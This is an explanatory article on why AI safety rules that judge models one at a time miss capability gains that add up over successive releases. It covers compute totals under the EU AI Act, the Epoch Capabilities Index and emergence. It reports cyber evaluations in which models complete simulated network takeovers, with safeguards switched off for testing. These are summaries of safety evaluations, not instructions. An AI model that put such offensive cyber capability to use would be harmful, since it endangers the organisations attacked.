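# Limits on the combined capability of successive AI training runs and releases

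## What is missed when AI models are judged one at a time?

A cumulative limit on AI caps the combined capability of a series of training runs and releases. Most existing safety rules instead apply to one model at a time. A developer tests each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, compares the results with a fixed threshold, and decides whether to release the model and with what safeguards. But dangerous abilities reach the world through the whole series, which includes many models from several companies.

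Only some quantities can be added up across a series of AI training runs and releases. This works for compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training, but mostly not for capability, meaning what a model can do. Risk can be added up only under conditions that someone has to state and check.

### From training run to release

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how it responds to text. A training run is one continuous period of training that produces or changes those weights. The first and biggest run is pre-training, in which computers process an enormous body of text and adjust the weights until the model predicts the next word well. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. In the shorter runs that follow, together called post-training, the developer teaches a checkpoint to follow instructions, write code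 or reason at length before it answers. A release makes a model, or a new version of it, available to people outside the company.

Checkpoints are easy to copy, so one pre-training run can have many descendants, which together form a lineage. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model on 26 December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that it had made by training the V3 base further, without a new pre-training run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many standard tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. V3 scores 133 on it and R1 nearly 140. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on that scale since September 2024, so the difference between these two releases, 25 days apart, equals roughly half a year of progress among the best models.

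Product names don't reliably show which releases share a training run or a model. OpenAI released versions of GPT-4o in May, August and November 2024, and an outsider cannot tell from the shared name whether they share a pre-training run. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a technical blog's roundup of vendors' announcements, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model despite their different names. Mythos has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Anthropic restricts it to customers it has approved. Drafters of a cumulative limit therefore have to decide early whether to count runs, models or releases.

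### What the rules measure

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V4-Pro model. Raw compute understates progress, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware. Effective compute corrects for that:

effective compute = physical training compute × algorithmic efficiency

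Algorithmic efficiency here means how much capability a training method gets from a given amount of compute, relative to an older method. If a method is three times as efficient as the old one, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the amount the old method would have needed to reach the same result.

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or halt. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. According to the brief, companies prefer capability thresholds as a compromise between limits on compute and limits on risk. Compute is easy to measure but only loosely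 related to danger, since a small model can be harmful and a large one benign. A limit on risk itself would be the most direct, as in aviation, where regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but AI lacks aviation's decades of accident data and well-understood ways of failing.

Companies and lawmakers commonly assess AI models one at a time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies published by December 2025. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. California's Senate Bill 53 and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act also refer to a single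 model. The bill requires large developers to publish how they assess whether "a frontier model" has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the code calls for at least one risk tier that "the model" has not reached.

Absolute risk is the full likelihood and severity of the harm people face once a model is available, while marginal risk is how much the model adds to a stated baseline. If the yearly chance of some attack is 1.0 per cent with existing tools and 1.2 per cent once a new model is available, the absolute risk is 1.2 per cent and the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. A model that repeats what any search engine already provides may have almost no marginal risk, even if its answers look alarming.

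### Five acceptable releases

In a hypothetical series of five releases, testers give each model troubleshooting problems from a dangerous biological procedure and record the share it solves. A new model may be released with ordinary safeguards if it scores less than 10 percentage points above the best model already available.

| Release | Problems solved | Gain over previous release | Gain over first release |
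|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | – | – |
| 2 | 28% | 8 points | 8 points |
| 3 | 36% | 8 points | 16 points |
| 4 | 44% | 8 points | 24 points |
| 5 | 52% | 8 points | 32 points |

Every release complies. Yet the fifth model solves more than two and a half times as many problems as the first, and a developer who had gone from 20 to 52 per cent in one step would have broken the rule by a wide margin. (The points are a convenience; equal gains on a test need not be equal gains in ability.)

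Results like this have three distinct causes, and a repair for one can leave the others untouched.

**Small steps escape assessment.** Thorough testing is slow and expensive, so a developer may reserve it for models that differ from the last one by more than a set amount, called the trigger. Suppose the scores above come from a quick screening test and the trigger for a full assessment is a gain of 10 points over the previous release. Only the first model gets the full assessment, so by the fifth, the developer is relying on a detailed study of a much weaker model. The developer can fix this by measuring each gain from the last fully assessed model. The third release, 16 points above the first, would then set off the trigger.

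**The baseline moves.** If the developer tests all five models in full but judges their marginal risk against the best models already available, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, and the marginal risk looks small every time. More testing would not help, because the problem is the comparison. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep", in which many models, each with an increase too small to cross a threshold, together produce a large one. It also notes that a careless company can shift the baseline for everybody by releasing a risky model. Comparing each model with the first release would stop the third, but developers dispute whether a fixed baseline is fair to a company whose competitors do not keep to one.

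**Risks accumulate even when every model passes.** Suppose instead that the line is fixed at 60 per cent, and the developer tests all five models against it in full and they pass. Older models can remain in use after a new release, especially open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights and the developer cannot undo the release. If each of the five models carries an independent 1 per cent chance per year of enabling a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent. This figure depends heavily on the risks being independent. If the same few attackers would simply switch to the newest model, the four older ones add little. Either way, every individual verdict was correct, so only a limit on the total could have caught the problem.

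The phrase "accumulative risk" often refers to something other than capability that grows across releases. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) uses it for risk that develops through repeated use of AI and the feedback between user and system. In its example, a person keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted. Each reply is acceptable, but over many sessions the assistant may make other explanations harder to consider. A single unchanged model could do this. In the five releases, by contrast, the models change, and the worry is mostly about severe events such as a biological attack. Li and colleagues allow that slow effects may contribute to a later catastrophe, but a study of one assistant's daily use would not detect a rise in dangerous capability from release to release.

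### How often the frontier moves

Leading models are now replaced quickly. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then through June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead of these, at 98 days. If a company judges marginal risk against the best model available, that comparison may therefore be out of date within two months.

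Many new AI models take the lead by a very small margin. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, o3-pro took the lead from o3 by less than half a point, and GPT-5 Pro took it from GPT-5 by 0.3 points. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a news report on Epoch's count, likewise describes the jumps between leaders as faster but smaller than those made by GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. Yet the top score rose by 36 points in the 27 months between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5.

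The exact number of changes is less reliable than the pace. Epoch AI counts any rise in its central estimate as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, and says that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. Recalculation can also reorder the models. The data used for the count put GPT-5.5 Pro just ahead of Claude Fable 5, but the September data reversed their order. Because the index measures general ability, a dangerous skill in one field may improve faster or slower than the overall score.

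The lead has changed again since that count. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top spot in late October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and by 11 November Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Subtracting older scores from that figure would be unwise because Epoch has also changed the statistical method behind the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Leaders are only a fraction of the models released. TecAdmin lists eight releases by four developers between 9 and 18 November 2026.

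### Whose releases to count

A total has to specify which releases it counts. Suppose the first three releases in the invented series come from one pre-training run, the fourth from a new run at the same company, and the fifth from a competitor. The gain is 16 points across the releases from the first run, 24 across all of that company's releases, and 32 across both companies' releases.

The lineage is probably the easiest of these to audit, at least when a single company carries out all the runs and holds the records. But the count returns to zero whenever that company pre-trains a new model, which makes a lineage limit easy to avoid. A developer-wide total does not reset in this way, and a company can comply with it alone because it controls everything in the sum. However, the total leaves out competitors' models, and a person who wants to misuse AI can pick whichever model serves best.

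For the public, then, the relevant figure is often the running maximum, which is the highest capability that any model released so far has reached, whoever made it. No company can hold that figure down alone. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index. For cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart report an estimate of about six to seven months. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. If those delays persist, restricting access to one company's best model gives the public some months before a comparable model is free to download, and limiting that company's releases gives no more time than that.

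## Do AI capability gains add up the way physical quantities do?

AI capability behaves more like temperature than like mass. Mass is what physicists call an extensive quantity, because it adds when objects combine. Two 1-kilogram bags of flour weigh 2 kilograms together. Temperature is an intensive quantity, because it does not add, so two cups of water at 40°C make a jug of water at 40°C. The one exception for AI is the amount of work that models do, which does add. A limit on combined capability makes sense only where capability adds up to a total.

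### Mass, temperature and carbon

The British physicist Norman Campbell worked out what makes addition legitimate in *Physics: The Elements* (1920). To measure mass, a person needs a way to order objects, such as a balance that shows which of two is heavier, and a way to combine them, such as putting both in one pan. Matching an object against copies of a standard weight then gives it a number. Adding these numbers makes sense because the combining itself behaves like addition: the order in which the weights go into the pan makes no difference, and each extra weight makes the pan heavier. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky turned such requirements into axioms in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). If a way of combining objects, written ∘, satisfies the axioms, then there is a measure φ for which

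φ(a ∘ b) = φ(a) + φ(b)

and the only choice left is the unit, such as kilograms or pounds.

In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by which comparisons they support. An ordinal scale gives only a ranking, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale, such as kilograms or kelvins, has a true zero. Even quantities on a ratio scale don't always add, since mixing two cups of water at 313 kelvin still gives water at 313 kelvin. A perfect scale of AI capability would therefore not show that two models' capabilities add up.

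Carbon dioxide is the best-known case in which a cumulative limit works. Emissions are a mass, so tonnes from any country and any decade can be added together. Warming is roughly proportional to the total, so each tonne adds about the same warming whoever emits it and whenever. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, estimated that every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. A limit on temperature can therefore be converted into a budget for total emissions.

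Training compute also adds, because it is a count of operations, but capability does not rise in proportion to the total. If we knew that the world had used 10²⁷ FLOP on training, we could infer little about what the best model can do unless we also knew how developers had divided the compute among runs.

### What one point on the index means

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the nearest thing AI has to a thermometer. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. Any one benchmark, or standard test, is useful only over a limited range: two strong models both score near 100 per cent on an easy test, and two weak ones both score near zero on a hard test. But some models have taken several of the same tests, and these overlaps make it possible to join the tests into one scale. The method gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark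 b a difficulty D and a slope α, and looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores under the formula

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. On an invented benchmark with a slope of 4, a model half a unit below the difficulty would score 12 per cent, a model half a unit above it 88 per cent, and a model a full unit above it 98 per cent. The same half-unit gain therefore raises a score of 50 per cent by 38 percentage points, but a score of 88 per cent by only 10.

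Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the index now uses Epoch AI's scores from 41 benchmarks. The formula does not fix the scale's zero or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets the zero and unit by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index is therefore an interval scale at best. A model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80, and the sum of DeepSeek V3's 133 and R1's 140 is meaningless.

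Adding differences between scores makes more sense than adding the scores themselves. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a 10-point jump is equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. If one release gains 3 points and its successor gains 4 more, the successor is 7 points above the starting model. That total measures the improvement along one line of models, not their combined capability. The equal spacing depends on the formula being roughly right, because capability gains can't be compared directly the way two lengths of wood can.

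A point on the index is easier to picture in terms of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of that horizon. At that rate, one point lengthens the horizon by about 15 per cent, and 10 points make it four times as long. Five points would add one hour to a one-hour horizon but 16 hours to a 16-hour horizon. A rule that allowed each release 5 points over the last would therefore allow ever larger additions in hours. Which unit a regulator should use depends on what the regulator fears, so measurement theory does not settle the choice.

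A gap of a few points on the index can mean a large difference in scores on a particular test or almost none. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 nano at about 139 and GPT-5 mini at about 142. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, GPT-5 nano solved 8 per cent and GPT-5 mini solved 19 per cent.

A single number also doesn't show which kind of ability has grown. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra led the general index in September 2026 with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. On the software engineering version of the index, Fable 5.1 led with 167 to Astra's 164. If neither model is better at everything, the two have no single ranking, let alone a sum. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot capture a model's abilities. They chose it for simplicity, though it predicts most benchmark scores fairly well. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities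 Index* tries four skills instead of one, partly because some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI.

The choice of tests also matters. According to Ho and colleagues, splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would make the same questions count about twice as much. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues more broadly that AI researchers often design benchmarks without formal checks of validity, reliability or calibration. Specialisation is a more immediate problem for a cumulative limit. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field, so a model that excelled at virology but was mediocre elsewhere could go almost unnoticed.

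### How models combine

The agreed way to combine masses is to put the objects in the same pan of a balance. People combine AI models in several ways, and the rule for calculating the combined capability differs for each.

For a single difficult task, the relevant measure is the running maximum, the highest score of any model released so far. In September 2026, a user with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol (162 on the index) could draw on Astra's 166, not the three models' sum of 492. The best model can differ by skill, though. Astra scored 170 in mathematics and Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering, so a user with both had a pair of scores that neither model had alone. A release can therefore extend what the public can do without having the highest overall score.

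A person with many tasks, or many attempts at the same one, benefits from every problem that any model solves. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the hardest 48 problems. Each run solved six, and together they solved eight. On a larger set of 290 problems, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that the best single run solved 29 per cent, while 57 per cent had been solved by some model in at least one run. The combined total was far less than the sum of the scores because the models mostly solved the same problems. Of the 165 solved problems, 140 had been solved in at least two of the six groups of runs that Epoch AI compared.

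Much of the union came from repeated runs rather than additional models. GPT-5 rose from 29 per cent in one run to 46 per cent over 32, and ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web, rose from 27 per cent in one run to 49 per cent over 16. Adding every other model's runs to ChatGPT Agent's raised the total only from 49 to 57 per cent. Repetition had diminishing returns, with GPT-5's second run adding 5.4 percentage points and its last 16 runs together adding 1.5. By March 2026, the benefit of pooling different models looked even smaller on the hardest tier. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38 per cent for ten runs of GPT-5.4 and 42 per cent for all runs of all models combined.

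Pooling answers from many attempts and models is only useful to someone who can recognise a right answer. Epoch AI has an answer key, and an attacker who tries to break into a computer usually sees at once whether it worked, but a mistake in a laboratory protocol might take weeks to discover. Repeated attempts and a wide choice of models therefore probably help more with cyberattacks than with biology.

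Models can also achieve more together than any of them does alone, because one can continue from where another stopped. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model built on a different model's progress, saving time and money. Tests of one model at a time can miss this effect. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers and governments consider interactions between models when they set thresholds.

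Running more copies of a model increases the amount of work done. A hundred copies that each check 1,000 lines of code an hour will check 100,000 lines in that hour. The work adds up much as mass does, at least while the jobs are separate. But more copies don't necessarily make a model able to do harder work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, runs models through long simulated cyberattacks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one such run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The price of one Opus run would pay for 71 runs of V4-Pro, yet on one of these simulations V4-Pro made less progress on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from seven months earlier that was not among the leaders even then. The number of copies also depends on the computers available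 to run them, which a limit on training does not restrict.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

Equal gains in capability can have very unequal effects, most clearly in long tasks where every step has to go right. If a model completes each step of a 32-step task with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole task with probability p³². That is about 3 per cent when p is 0.90, 14 per cent when p is 0.94, and 52 per cent when p is 0.98. The first gain of 4 percentage points per step therefore adds about 10 points to the chance of finishing, while the second adds about 39.

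Repeated attempts can make up for low reliability when failure does little harm. Twenty independent attempts by the 0.90 model have about a 50 per cent chance of at least one success, almost the same as a single attempt by the 0.98 model. The number of attempts needed rises as steps become less reliable. In an example from Epoch AI, a model that gets each step of a ten-step mathematics problem right half the time would need about 709 attempts to have an even chance of solving it at least once.

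AISI has a test with exactly 32 steps. "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network, from first exploration to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The following results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and the follow-up, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model or checkpoint | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
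|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |

The two Mythos checkpoints belong to the same model, and AISI notes that large jumps do not always need a new release. With only ten attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be luck. However, the later checkpoint also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

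The averages give a rough check on the formula. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and the earlier Mythos checkpoint completed 22. If all steps are equally hard and the first failure ends the attempt, these averages imply a reliability per step of about 95.3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 97.6 per cent for Mythos. Opus 4.6 should then finish 22 per cent of its attempts and Mythos 46 per cent. In AISI's tests, with ten attempts each, Opus 4.6 finished none and Mythos finished 30 per cent. Both results are lower than the formula predicts, but with so few attempts, chance could explain the difference.

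There are better reasons to doubt that the steps are equal and independent. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, which suggests that a few hard steps stop most attempts. Models also have room to recover from mistakes, since they made more progress as AISI let them use more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), up to a limit of 100 million. Mistakes can also carry over into later steps. *CyScenarioBench*, from the security company Irregular, reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence or repair their own errors. The formula can therefore be too pessimistic where a model can retry and too optimistic where one hard step stops it, so multiplying scores from separate tests will not reliably forecast a whole attack.

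Small gains on short tasks can accompany a very large gain on a long one. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no planted route for the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

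Most other comparisons put Sol and GPT-6 Astra much closer together. They were 4 points apart on the general index, which is about three and a half months of progress at the usual pace of the best models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates on single tasks in three areas. Sol scored 94 per cent and Astra 100 per cent in simulated network attacks, 85 and 100 per cent in finding and exploiting software flaws, and 51 and 52 per cent in evading detection. Nobody would have predicted from these scores alone that Astra would succeed every time on a test that Sol always failed.

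AISI's test was easier than a real attack in important ways. The network had no security team to respond, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models more access than AISI had intended. The results show how sharply two models can differ on one long task, but not that either Astra model could break into a well-defended organisation.

Once a model's success rate on a test reaches 100 per cent, further gains on that test show up only in other measures, such as cost and time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The same money therefore pays for about two and a half times as many successful runs, but a capability threshold would not reflect this increase in the amount of work.

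### Are sudden abilities real?

Researchers have argued for years about whether AI abilities really appear in sudden jumps as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, for example, the smaller versions got nearly all multi-digit addition and subtraction problems wrong, and performance rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. If dangerous abilities arrive like this, a series of harmless releases is little evidence that the next one will be harmless.

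Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often comes from the scoring method. Suppose a five-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. When a model's accuracy per digit rises from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, its share of correct answers rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent, so steady improvement looks sudden. When the three researchers gave partial credit instead, the curves for GPT-3's arithmetic became much smoother. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods that give no partial credit.

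This is the same mathematics as for the 32 steps, and it is less reassuring than the word "mirage" suggests. Partial credit may be the right way to study how a skill develops, but a break-in that gets through 31 of 32 steps may still fail. For many kinds of harm the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, so the consequences can jump even when the underlying skill grew smoothly. The reply by Schaeffer and colleagues is more useful for forecasting, because a developer who measures the reliability of each step may foresee a jump that isn't yet visible in the final success rate.

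Later work found that some jumps remain even under scoring methods that give partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predict text instead of by their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction error fell below a certain value, and then it improved. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) showed that training smaller models further on a task makes the ability appear at a smaller scale. They used this pattern to predict, in some cases, when the ability would appear in models with up to four times as much training compute. This helps a developer planning its next large run, but it is less useful to outsiders who cannot train the smaller models.

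Epoch AI suggests that if some model has solved a problem even once, later models are more likely to solve it reliably. A safety tester who reports only average success leaves out which problems were solved occasionally. The record for a series of models should include rare successes on dangerous tasks, because the next few releases may succeed at those tasks routinely.

A change in the overall pace of progress is harder to recognise than a new ability on one test. When Ho and colleagues applied their method to artificial data, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months under moderate noise, but it also raised false alarms in 38 per cent of cases where the pace had not changed. In the real data they found a likely break in April 2024, when progress went from about 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on the paper's original scale. In 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially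 exceeded the trend AISI had estimated, in which the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time doubled every 4.7 months. Because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, it could not tell whether this was a one-off break or the start of a faster trend.

### A hundred small runs and one large one

Scaling laws are regular patterns that researchers have found between the resources used in training and the performance of the resulting model. The one that Ho and colleagues use has the form

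C = k log F + b

where C is capability, F is the training compute in FLOP, and b reflects the quality of the training method. They estimate k at 0.168, using natural logarithms and the paper's own scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Because of the logarithm, capability depends on how many times the compute has multiplied. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP brings the same gain as going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, although the second step takes ten times as much additional compute.

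Suppose a developer has 10²⁵ FLOP to use. It could train a hundred models with 10²³ FLOP each, or one model with the whole amount. Both plans would count equally toward a limit on total compute. With the same method, however, the hundred small models would all have about the same capability, and the single large model would be ahead of the best of them by 0.168 × log 100, or about 0.77 units. The best models have gained about 0.55 units a year, so that lead equals roughly 17 months of progress.

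The size of the lead is uncertain because the estimate of k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 between families. The lead could therefore be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.92 units. The small runs may also be more useful than the formula implies. Together they could solve more problems than any one of them, and developers use small runs as experiments to improve their methods, which raises b for every later run.

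The result changes if the runs build on one another. If a developer trains a model with 10²³ FLOP and then keeps training the same weights until the total reaches 10²⁵, the model should ideally end up close to the capability of the single large run. The second 10²³ FLOP doubles the model's training compute and adds about 0.12 units of capability, while the hundredth adds less than 0.002. Compute therefore adds up across runs that continue training the same model, but not across runs that train separate models. Even when compute adds up, capability does not grow in proportion to it.

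Later training in a lineage can also improve a model far more than this formula predicts, because developers change the method and the data as well as the amount of compute, as DeepSeek did when it made R1 from V3. The formula was fitted to models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, so it is of little use for predicting gains from a new recipe.

Model lineages are not always separate. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, so a small run can benefit from compute that went into somebody else's large run. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimates of algorithmic progress because the compute of the final run may not account for what such a model can do. Anyone who totals training compute has to decide whether to count the stronger model's compute toward the new model.

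## How is training compute totalled over a series of runs?

The European Union has the most detailed rules for totalling training compute. Under them, a developer counts nearly all the compute it uses on a model from the large pre-training run onwards, but leaves out the compute used to train a stronger model whose outputs it used. This method suits a single line of models, but it can mislead when someone adds the totals of several models or when a model passes from one company to another.

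### The 10²⁵ FLOP line

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most advanced models on the market. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes it has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still has that figure.

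The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out most of the arithmetic for totalling training compute. The guidelines do not bind companies, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

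A provider has to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. If it expects to cross the line, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise it has to keep watching its compute use, because later training could still take the model over. The guidelines offer two ways to make the estimate. One uses the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved

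For example, 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 29 days, perform about 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The other method uses the design of the model, and works for many large language models:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the individual numbers in the weights. The factor of 6 comes from the operations needed per parameter for each token: about two to process the token and about four more to work out the adjustments. A model with 220 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens also comes to about 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

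Providers may use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. If a provider reports 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true total could therefore be anywhere from 0.63 × 10²⁵ to 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which could be above or below the 10²⁵ threshold. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek V4-Pro is 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3 per cent below the threshold.

### Which releases count as one model

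The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with the large pre-training run and to include everything the same provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release. If OpenAI or Anthropic trains one of its existing models further and sells the result under a new name, the two products count as versions of one model under EU law. A new large pre-training run starts a new model, and the compute count begins again.

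In its FAQ on the Act, the European Commission explains why it treats every descendant of a pre-training run as the same model. Developers often make small changes to models already on the market, and nobody has yet found a good boundary between changes that matter and changes that don't. The rule at least gives companies legal certainty, but outsiders may need unpublished details about the training to tell whether a release is a new model.

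The rule also affects deadlines. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. According to the Commission, a version released today may get the same extension if it is derived from one of those models, so developers can release a powerful upgrade under a deadline that lawmakers intended for its predecessor.

According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025), earlier Commission working documents would have applied a limit of one third to the original provider as well, so that a large enough modification by the same company created a new model. The final guidelines keep that limit only for other companies. This makes it harder for a developer to restart the count by splitting its training into stages, but two very different versions may legally count as the same model. The Act partly compensates by requiring providers of the most advanced models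 to assess those models' risks throughout their lifecycle.

### What goes into the total

As a general rule, a provider counts all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This always includes computation that directly changes the weights. The guidelines also settle several harder cases, though they do not give a reason for each.

| Use of compute | Counted? | Reason in the guidelines |
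|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | Intended to improve the model |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes, including discarded samples | The developer needed all the samples to select the best |
| Training weights that the developer merges or reuses | Yes | None beyond the general rule |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | It may be impossible to tell from other public data |
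| Evaluations and red-teaming (simulated misuse) | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | Only people learn from them |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | None |
| Training reward models and similar helpers | No | None |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | None |

Synthetic data is training data that a computer program, often another AI model, has produced. If a developer generates 100 worked solutions and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. But if it generates them as an experiment and throws them all away, it counts none of that compute. An auditor would have to know how the developer used the data, which a record of chip-hours alone would not show.

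Reasoning models raise a similar problem. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, and training reinforces those that score well. A separate reward model may do the scoring. The total excludes the compute used to train the reward model. The compute used to generate the attempts probably counts under the general rule, because the model learns from them. The guidelines do not explicitly discuss this case.

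Excluding parent models, the stronger models used in distillation, has the largest effect. One practical defence is that a company training on a competitor's outputs usually cannot know how much compute the competitor used. That defence is weaker when one company owns both models.

### One lineage, three totals

Suppose a developer spends 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training and 0.5 × 10²⁵ on post-training, and releases the result as model A. The developer then trains A further to make model B, and uses B's outputs to train a smaller model, C, from scratch. The following figures are in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

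| Stage | Compute spent | Released model | Model's cumulative compute |
|---|---|---|---|
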